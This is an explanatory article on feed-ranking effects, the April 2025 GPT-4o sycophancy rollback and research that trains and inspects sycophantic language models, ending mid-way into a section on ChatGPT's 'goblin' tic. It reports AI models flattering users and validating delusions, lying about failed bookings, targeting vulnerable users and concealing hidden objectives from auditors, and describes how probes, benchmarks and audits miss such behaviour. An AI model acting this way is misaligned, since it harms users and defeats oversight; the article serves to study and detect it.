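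The Meta study found no political effect, but it had no group that was new to the algorithm, so it does not show that feed algorithms have no influence on politics. Gauthier and colleagues would also have found no political effect on X if they had tested only what happens when people switch the algorithm off. Whether Meta's algorithm changed people's views before 2020 is unknown. Facebook and Instagram differ from X in content and ownership, so finding out would take a separate experiment with people who have not used those platforms' algorithmic feeds.

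Experiments in which people leave a platform partly fit the follow-list explanation. In a 2018 experiment, people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. Unlike a change of feed, deactivation cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But it also removes everything else on the platform, so the experiment doesn't show whether follow lists caused the change.

In an experiment on X published in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in people's algorithmic feeds, and this changed affective polarization. Replacing the whole feed had no such effect in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. The two findings are compatible because switching feeds changes the amount of news, entertainment and activism all at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. Re-ranking one kind of post resembles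 ablation inside a model, except that Piccardi's team measured the result in people and needed neither X's cooperation nor its weights.

X has since replaced the ranker that Gauthier and colleagues studied, so the effects measured in 2023 may be larger, smaller or quite different today. According to Social Media Today, Musk says that AI alone has driven the feed since November 2025. Outsiders have much more of Phoenix's code than they had of the old ranker's, but measuring Phoenix's effect on users' opinions would still require another experiment. The old ranker may still have some influence, because the new system draws many candidate posts from the accounts a person follows, and some people presumably found those accounts through the old ranker. Phoenix's weights would not show which accounts these were.

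## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

The academics who studied X's feed had neither its production weights nor the company's logs. OpenAI had both for ChatGPT when it updated GPT-4o, the chatbot's default model, in April 2025, and it also had the results of an A/B test. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes conversations that users posted online. In one, ChatGPT suggested investing $30,000 in a joke business that sold excrement on a stick. In another, it praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

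OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was longer and followed on 2 May. In a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add much that the company left out. They and their colleagues interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

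### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users started complaining about flattery right away, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

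The stopgap led some outsiders to a wrong diagnosis. Willison (2025), a software developer's blog post, compared the old and new system prompts. The old one included a line telling the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. An OpenAI employee had blamed the original system message, and the post at first presented that line as the cause. According to a later correction, OpenAI had ruled this out, and other observers said the line was much older than the problem. An old instruction cannot by itself explain a new behaviour, although it may have increased the flattery that the new weights produced.

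The new prompt changed the context but not the weights. OpenAI says this quickly removed much of the harm but gives no figures. For a time, many users had the new weights with the new instructions, so OpenAI could have measured the effect by using its logs to compare how often ChatGPT flattered people before and after the change. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect outputs less than further training does.

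### How the reward signals combined

OpenAI develops an update by testing many small changes to the training process separately and then combining them in one model. Training starts with examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts and several reward signals score them. Among other things, the signals measure whether an answer is correct and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave.

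The April update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It has not published the formula, but a weighted average is the simplest possibility. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the ratings have a share λ of the total weight, the frank answer leads by

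> 0.2(1 − λ) − 0.4λ = 0.2 − 0.6λ

Training switches from favouring frankness to favouring flattery when λ rises above one third. This can happen even if nobody changes the primary signal, because adding any new signal reduces the primary signal's share.

Separate tests can miss the problem. Suppose engineers try two new signals, each of which favours flattery by 0.4 and takes a fifth of the weight. With either one alone, the frank answer still leads:

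> 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08

With both, it falls behind:

> 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.04

Besides the user ratings, the update included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that they contributed to the flattery when combined.

How much ratings reward flattery depends on who gives them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. People chose the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and it was often largest where agreeing was appropriate. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on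 answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries. ChatGPT's ratings are probably more like Chatbot Arena's, since they also come from users judging answers to their own questions, but only OpenAI has the data to check this.

The evidence on memory is weaker. OpenAI had seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that they did so generally. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that inserting a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of about seven percentage points across 14 models. A test without stored memories would miss this effect.

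### Why the checks did not stop the release

OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but none of these tests measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. OpenAI researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

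Engineers had built many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of the version that became the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. OpenAI's spokesperson defended the measure by saying that people return to a useful product. But people may also return to a product that flatters them, and return rates do not distinguish between the two.

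OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the update added as a training reward. If users tend to rate flattery highly, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and its A/B test results improve. The A/B test was therefore a poor check on the new reward signal.

Choosing HH from among the candidates may also have contributed to the sycophancy. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, repeatedly copying the most successful of many learners brought out behaviour that ordinary training on the same reward did not. OpenAI selected only once, but that selection could still have favoured a version that users returned to more often, even if no reward signal had measured return visits.

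The last check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experts talk to the model and judge how it feels to use. Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH seemed off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the A/B results and released HH, which it later called the wrong decision. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when the metrics looked good.

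The A/B test may have correctly measured what most users liked, despite the public complaints. Those complaints came from the most vocal users, and Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said some people had enjoyed the new personality. A person may also like each flattering answer when it arrives and object only after seeing the pattern in other people's screenshots.

### What inspection could have explained

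The update gave GPT-4o a new disposition to flatter users, which was in its weights. Researchers could have run the updated model, HH, and the previous version on the same questions, looked for differences in their activations, and removed the features that might be responsible to see whether the flattery stopped. Others have since studied sycophancy this way in laboratory models. In its two accounts of the update, OpenAI mentions no such inspection before the release.

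A simpler test of the model's answers would probably have been enough, since the flattery was obvious in them. But OpenAI had to decide to measure sycophancy and to delay the release if the result was bad. Without that decision, better tools for looking inside the model would have made little difference.

Inspection would be more valuable for subtler flattery. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by VentureBeat, argued that GPT-4o drew attention because it was so bad at being a sycophant, and that future systems would be harder to catch. A model that agreed tactfully might pass a vibe check, but its activations could still show that it represented the user's claim as false while endorsing it.

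To find out which training change caused the flattery, OpenAI would have to compare training runs. With three suspected changes, it could train eight versions, one for each combination of changes, and score each for sycophancy. This would separate the effect of each change from the effects of combining them. Repeating the runs with more or less emphasis on the ratings would show how much emphasis made the model sycophantic.

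OpenAI does not appear to have published an experiment of this kind. In May 2025 it called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have" contributed. The GPT-5 system card, published three months later, mentions the rollback and the new system prompt but reports no test of the causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite. They report that teams at OpenAI examined what went into HH and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked, but they do not say how the teams established this. The ratings are therefore a plausible main cause, and people inside the company support that explanation, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

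*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, draws a similar distinction. It finds OpenAI's account informative about the launch decision but less so about where the sycophancy came from. It also points out that OpenAI never promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. More evidence may come from the courts or regulators. According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention.

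### The reported crises

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases in which people had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was the default for only a few days, but the reported harms extended over months, so it can explain at most some of them. Altman had begun receiving strange emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in April, had started talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March.

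The rollback did not remove sycophancy either. It restored GG, a late-March version that OpenAI described as more balanced. But Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding, which OpenAI wanted to keep.

To find out whether flattery caused any of these crises, researchers would need to know how similar people fared with a less flattering version, or without ChatGPT. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for signs of psychological distress. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people prone to delusional thinking, who might make up 5% to 15% of the population, were among the most vulnerable to constant validation. GG's weights could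 help explain why it validated a delusion, but not why one user recovered after a few hours while another was still absorbed months later. Transcripts of such conversations provide some of the missing evidence.

### GPT-4o and OpenAI's tests after the rollback

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. To train it, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test messages, the GPT-5 system card gives a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests on real traffic, GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers 69% less often to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These comparisons are with the GPT-4o of that summer, so they do not show how sycophantic HH had been. The card also does not specify whether the same grader was used for the training score and the later measurements.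 If it was, GPT-5 may have learned partly to produce answers that the grader scored well, much as HH had learned to produce answers that people rated highly.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, according to a timeline in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day, OpenAI (2026) reported. Some users were so attached to it that they tried to build their own replacements, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's programming interface after it left ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

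OpenAI says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This is another feedback loop through users, because people who had grown used to one model's manner helped determine how later models behaved. Commercial pressure worked in the same direction. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

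OpenAI's more recent safety reports on ChatGPT's default models emphasize long conversations more. *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) describe tests in which simulated users react to the model's answers in long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Neither has a separate section on sycophancy. OpenAI has also begun replaying past conversations through new models before release, as described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

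In the August 2026 tests, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in simulated conversations about self-harm were acceptable, compared with 96.7% for its predecessor. OpenAI called this a statistically significant decline but released the model, reporting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses. Those experiments tested for bad answers, whereas the A/B test of HH had mainly shown how much people liked the model. OpenAI said it would continue monitoring after launch and investigate why the simulated and real conversations gave different results.

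## Experiments that train flattering models and look inside them

Researchers outside OpenAI have run controlled training experiments of the kind that would help explain its April 2025 update. They use smaller models, where they can choose the reward signal and examine the weights afterwards. These conditions give interpretability its best chance of explaining flattery.

### Training on simulated users' ratings

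In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a chatbot on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with other language models playing the users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in almost all of the test situations.

In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, training used their ratings as the reward, and the next round started with the new weights. This is a small-scale version of the feedback loop through retraining. The conversations started from about 128,000 openings of four kinds.

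| Conversation | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage them |
| Booking | Answers that did not mention that the booking had failed | Claim that it had succeeded, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice | Conversations in which they tried something harmful and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more of them went ahead |
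| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion weights, changed in the same way.

In real therapy-style conversations, many people would rate an honest answer more highly than encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population of users, each with a background written by a language model. Most users seemed independent and rewarded good advice, while the rest seemed gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and rewarded encouragement. Even when this smaller group made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while advising everyone else properly. It did so even when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility, so it must have told the groups apart by other differences.

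Even a small group of vulnerable users can affect training. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and give a thumbs-up only to encouragement, while the rest give one only to good advice. A chatbot that gives everyone good advice gets a thumbs-up from 98% of users, and one that encourages everyone gets a thumbs-up from 2%. To get a thumbs-up from everyone, a chatbot has to identify the vulnerable users and encourage them while giving the rest good advice.

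### What ordinary tests miss

A company that watched only its average rating would see those two points as a small improvement. A tester who tried the chatbot on 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance (0.98^50) of missing every vulnerable user. Public benchmarks may be even less likely to detect the behaviour, because their questions may contain none of the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test on their models. The scores often did not change even when every user had rewarded harmful answers, and in the 2% version they were the same as before training.

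Attempts to prevent the problem sometimes made it harder to detect. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training data, making up as much as 75% of it in some runs. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. They also had another language model remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to catch.

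The model's written reasoning was not a reliable guide either. When Williams and colleagues let the therapy model reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the situation.

The simulated users followed instructions, so the experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people would give them. The nearest evidence from real people comes from Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people evaluating their answers to factual and programming questions. Those evaluators were outsiders, about whom a model usually knows nothing. Users are easier to target because they tell a chatbot a good deal about themselves.

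Williams and colleagues studied their models' behavior rather than their internals, but one of their comparisons would suit interpretability research well. The trained model gave harmful advice in one conversation and sound advice in another that differed only in the description of the user's character. The weights were the same in both runs. A researcher could copy activations from one run into the other to find where the description of the user changes the advice.

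### A direction for sycophancy

Researchers often look for sycophancy inside a model by treating it as a direction in the activations. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) automated this in *Persona vectors*, starting from a description of a trait in ordinary language. A language model turns the description into pairs of opposing instructions, such as "always agree with the user" and "be frank even when it is unwelcome", and writes questions that might bring the trait out. The model under study then answers the same questions under both instructions. The researchers average its activations separately for answers that show the trait and answers that do not, then subtract one average from the other to get the direction.

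Real activations are lists of thousands of numbers. To see how the method works with only two, suppose the averages are (5, 2) for sycophantic answers and (1, 5) for frank ones. The difference is

> v = (5, 2) − (1, 5) = (4, −3)

As an arrow this has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the direction (0.8, −0.6). To monitor a new answer whose activations are (4, 3), we measure how far it lies along that direction:

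> 0.8 × 4 − 0.6 × 3 = 1.4

The sycophantic average scores 2.8 on this scale and the frank average scores −2.2, so the new answer is closer to the sycophantic end. To steer the model, we change its activations while it is writing. Subtracting twice the direction turns (4, 3) into (2.4, 4.2), which scores −0.6, and the model's calculation continues from those values.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, mainly with three traits: sycophancy, evil and a tendency to make things up. The score just before a reply began had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.83 with how strongly the reply showed the trait (a perfect match would be 1). Much of this correlation came from distinguishing instructions that openly encouraged the trait from those that discouraged it, which is easier than predicting which of two ordinary conversations will go wrong. When they trained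 the models further on various datasets, the resulting shift along each trait's direction had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.97 with the change in behaviour.

Researchers can also use the same directions to flag data before training. For each example, they compare the answer in the dataset with the answer the model would give by itself. If the dataset's answer lies much further along the sycophancy direction, training on it will probably make the model more sycophantic. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats persona vectors as a counterpart to shaping a model's character through data, because people can use them to monitor and adjust a trait without retraining.

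How well a sycophancy direction steers a model depends on how researchers build it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) compared three versions. The one that steered best came from example replies that included a short statement of agreement or disagreement, such as an apology for the supposed mistake.

### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

Human preferences have long been the main suspected cause of sycophancy. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that chatbots echo users' stated views. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers, and that models trained to predict people's preferences often score those answers higher too. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, point out that later papers often repeated this explanation without checking whether sycophancy was already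 present before preference training.

Checking this requires the weights from each stage of training. A model learns to predict text in pretraining, to imitate example answers in instruction tuning, and to favour answers that a judge preferred in preference training. Most developers release only the finished model, but Yang and colleagues found three small ones whose developers had published the intermediate weights and most of the training data. Their three sycophancy tests measure how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it sides with an opinion the user has stated (50% would be neutral), and how often it flatters or shields people who ask for personal advice. The table gives the scores in per cent.

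| Test | Model | Pretraining | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
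| Flatters in personal matters | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. The largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3 on opinions, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

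Yang and colleagues then used a sycophancy direction to score the training data. Examples from instruction tuning and preference training scored about equally on average, but instruction tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples. In all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from instruction tuning.

The highest-scoring datasets tended to involve personas, named individuals and words such as "pleased" and "glad", so the direction may pick up a warm tone as well as agreement at the expense of accuracy. When the researchers steered the models strongly with it on 20 questions based on mistaken beliefs, the average sycophancy rating rose from 23 to 49.5 out of 100 in SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28 in OLMo 3. Yang and colleagues treat the data scores as suggestive rather than as proof of causation. Retraining a model without the highest-scoring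 datasets would be a stronger test.

The study does not rule out human preferences as a partial cause of sycophancy. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the instruction data, so people's preferences may have entered earlier, through that data. In all three models, the chosen answers in the preference data also lay further towards sycophancy than the rejected ones. The study covers ordinary preference training, in which users did not rate answers to their own questions. It is quite possible that most sycophancy comes from earlier stages and that a particular reward signal, such as the one OpenAI added, can still make one version much worse.

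Yang and colleagues say that neither part of their investigation would have been possible with only the weights of the finished models.

### How a model gives in

Interpretability researchers have made more progress on the mechanism. Wang and colleagues traced what happens in a model's layers when a user insists on something false, and argued that the model still represents the correct answer internally but overrides it.

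In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) looked for the model components responsible for sycophancy. They asked two small models factual questions, expressed polite doubt about the answers and recorded how often the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the models' activations, to detect these reversals. In Gemma-3-4B, the best probe was right 99.6% of the time. But steering the models along the direction found by this kind of probe improved them little and sometimes made them produce nonsense.

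Steering worked better in a small number of attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier words into the current calculation. It reduced the share of correct answers the model gave up from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. The heads that mattered most attended unusually strongly to the user's expression of doubt. This is part of a mechanism by which the user's doubt acts through particular heads to make the model reverse its answer, and nobody could have found it by reading transcripts.

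In Llama, a plain instruction to stay truthful did nearly as well as steering the heads. After the user's challenge, Llama was right 37.2% of the time by default, 48.2% with the instruction and 49.3% with the steered heads. In Gemma, the figures were 42.6%, 48.1% and 53.6%.

A successful intervention also does not prove that researchers have found the cause of sycophancy, because they may have strengthened something that counteracts it instead of weakening the process that produces it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered Gemma 2 27B with a direction built for sycophancy and with ready-made directions for characters such as a sceptic. From a starting rate of 59.7%, the sycophancy direction cut sycophantic answers by 8.9 percentage points and the sceptic direction cut them by 9.6. In Qwen 3 32B, where the starting rate was 84%, the sycophancy direction cut them by 20.9 points and the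 sceptic direction by 18.1.

Another difficulty is that sycophancy may not be one thing. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained probes on cases where a model gave in on a fact and tested them on cases where it gave in on an opinion, and the other way round. They measured the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen sycophantic answer above a randomly chosen frank one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

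| Probe trained on | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

In Gemma, one probe would work fairly well for flattery about both facts and opinions, but in Llama, a monitor built from factual cases would miss much of the flattery about opinions. The two steering directions were also nearly the same in Gemma but almost unrelated in Llama. A company would therefore have to repeat this work for each model it releases.

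Baez and colleagues took the activations from the end of the finished reply, when the model had already agreed or disagreed. Predicting sycophancy before the reply is harder. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tried to do this with models of 1 to 1.5 billion weights. Their first attempt on Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.81, but it used only 52 conversations, each described by 1,536 numbers. With so many numbers, some direction will almost always separate 52 cases, even if the labels mean nothing. On questions not used to find the direction, the score fell to 0.53. With more data it reached 0.58, and in Llama-3.2-1B it was 0.55.

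The same procedure detected with perfect accuracy whether the user had pushed back, so the method worked. Larger models may contain a clearer signal before they reply, but a high score is weak evidence unless researchers obtained it on new questions.

Part of the problem is that the signal is small. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared activations from 948 social situations under instructions that produced different kinds of sycophancy. The situation accounted for most of the variation, and the kind of sycophancy shifted the activations only slightly.

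Reading activations is worthwhile only if it adds something to reading the text. In *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), a study of models that reason in writing before they answer, activation probes beat classifiers given only the text by 15.2 percentage points in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. In two Qwen models, the advantage was 3 to 5 points for the strongest cases of sycophancy and disappeared under a looser definition.

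### Blind audits

In all of these studies the researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find a problem without being told what it was. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, they trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, whether or not users would want it. (A reward model supplies the reward signal.) They invented biases for these reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained their model on documents describing these biases. They also trained it to conceal its objective. Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

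Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used features extracted from the activations, trick questions and searches of the training data. No team had the weights without the data, so the exercise cannot show how much inspecting the internals helped by itself. The data were also unusually informative because they included documents that described the biases outright, which a company's rating logs would not.

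More recent work suggests that internals can sometimes be enough. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in words and a second to reconstruct the activations from the description. The reconstruction can succeed only if the description contains real information. With this tool, automated investigators could work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without seeing its training data. Anthropic also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

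The largest comparison, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), had less favourable results. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which fed the model many different fragments of text to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that examined activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but slightly lowered it on models with stronger training against confessing.

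One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the internal tools helped the agent discover this. A tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation helped in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the users the model invented kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

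A likely reason for the failure is that several of the internal tools read activations from 50 general-purpose questions. A feature that responds to Anthropic researchers will not be active if none appears in the context. The weights always contain the disposition, but most current tools can detect it only when an input triggers it. An investigator looking for the 2% of vulnerable users would face the same difficulty unless the logs contained some of their conversations.

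These models learned their behaviours through narrow, deliberate training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cautions that results from them may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved towards practical investigation. For years its main goal was a complete account of how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, it describes a shift to monitoring models for misbehaviour that they do not put into words and to tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. (Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.)

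One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Another reason is the growing number of real incidents to investigate. Investigators often need to find out what the model was "thinking" or what in its context led it to act, and they can study either only if someone has kept a record of that context.

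### Why the ratings still had to be known

Suppose investigators had only the weights of the therapy chatbot from the 2% experiment and some conversations in which it gave harmful advice. They could look for a feature that represents the user as dependent or easily led. They could reasonably hope to find one, since the method of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can already recover traits such as a user's occupation from activations. Removing the feature would show whether it caused the harmful advice. If they also had the original Llama weights, they could show that the later training introduced the behaviour.

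Investigators still could not tell why the training had rewarded the behaviour. Williams and colleagues note that a model which has learned to exploit certain users can look the same as one with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker. The company needs to change its reward signal in the first case and find out who tampered with the training in the second. The answers the model trained on would not distinguish the two cases either, because both could include the same harmful answers marked as good. Investigators would also need to know who marked them and why.

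The weights also do not record how many people are at risk. Williams and colleagues obtained targeted behaviour whether 2% or 10% of users were vulnerable. In a service with a million users, those shares would be 20,000 and 100,000 people.

Models also differ in which kinds of pressure sway them. When Aamir and Bin Adil challenged correct answers, Qwen switched to a wrong one 50% of the time if the user asked whether it was sure and 38% of the time if the user said the answer was upsetting. For Llama, the figures were 38% and 52%. Which model gives a group of users more false answers could therefore depend on how those users tend to argue.

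Williams and colleagues knew which users had rewarded the harmful answers because they had designed the users themselves. A company would have to use its rating logs to compare how different kinds of users rated the same kind of answer, because an average over all users would hide the differences.

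## How OpenAI traced a verbal habit in ChatGPT

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors in answers about unrelated subjects. This was a much less serious problem than the flattery of April 2025, but OpenAI has published a fuller diagnosis of it. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward signal for one optional personality and reports that it spread from there to the rest of ChatGPT. The investigators relied on production logs, reward scores and training records, and OpenAI does not report inspecting weights or activations.

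### From a word count to one personality

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the conversation needs. OpenAI included the word "goblin" in its check only because a safety researcher had come across it a few times and asked colleagues to count it. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

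Growth in ChatGPT's traffic cannot fully explain the increases, because it would have raised the counts for both words by about the same factor. But people might have been asking more about fantasy games, or goblins might have become popular online. The counts also include appropriate uses of a word, and when OpenAI later checked "frog", it found that most uses were legitimate.

The rise did not look especially alarming at the time. A few months later GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger one, and OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personality settings. Users could choose a personality, which put a particular system prompt into the context. The one called "Nerdy" told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to undercut pretension with playful language. It accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses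 gives the relative rates:

> Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 ≈ 26.7
>
> All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 ≈ 0.342
>
> Ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78

Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent under Nerdy as elsewhere. OpenAI argues persuasively that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. Users who choose a nerdy personality would need an extraordinary interest in goblins to account for a 78-fold difference, though they may well talk about them more than others do. The system prompt is a more serious alternative explanation, since a model told to be playful might mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for it. OpenAI says the prompt explains part of the quirkiness.

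These figures also don't show that the habit had spread beyond Nerdy. The rate elsewhere was 0.342 times ChatGPT's average. If that average had still been 2.75 times its original level, the rate elsewhere would have been slightly below the original level (0.342 × 2.75 ≈ 0.94). The average was presumably higher by then, but OpenAI gives no figure for it.

### The reward signal

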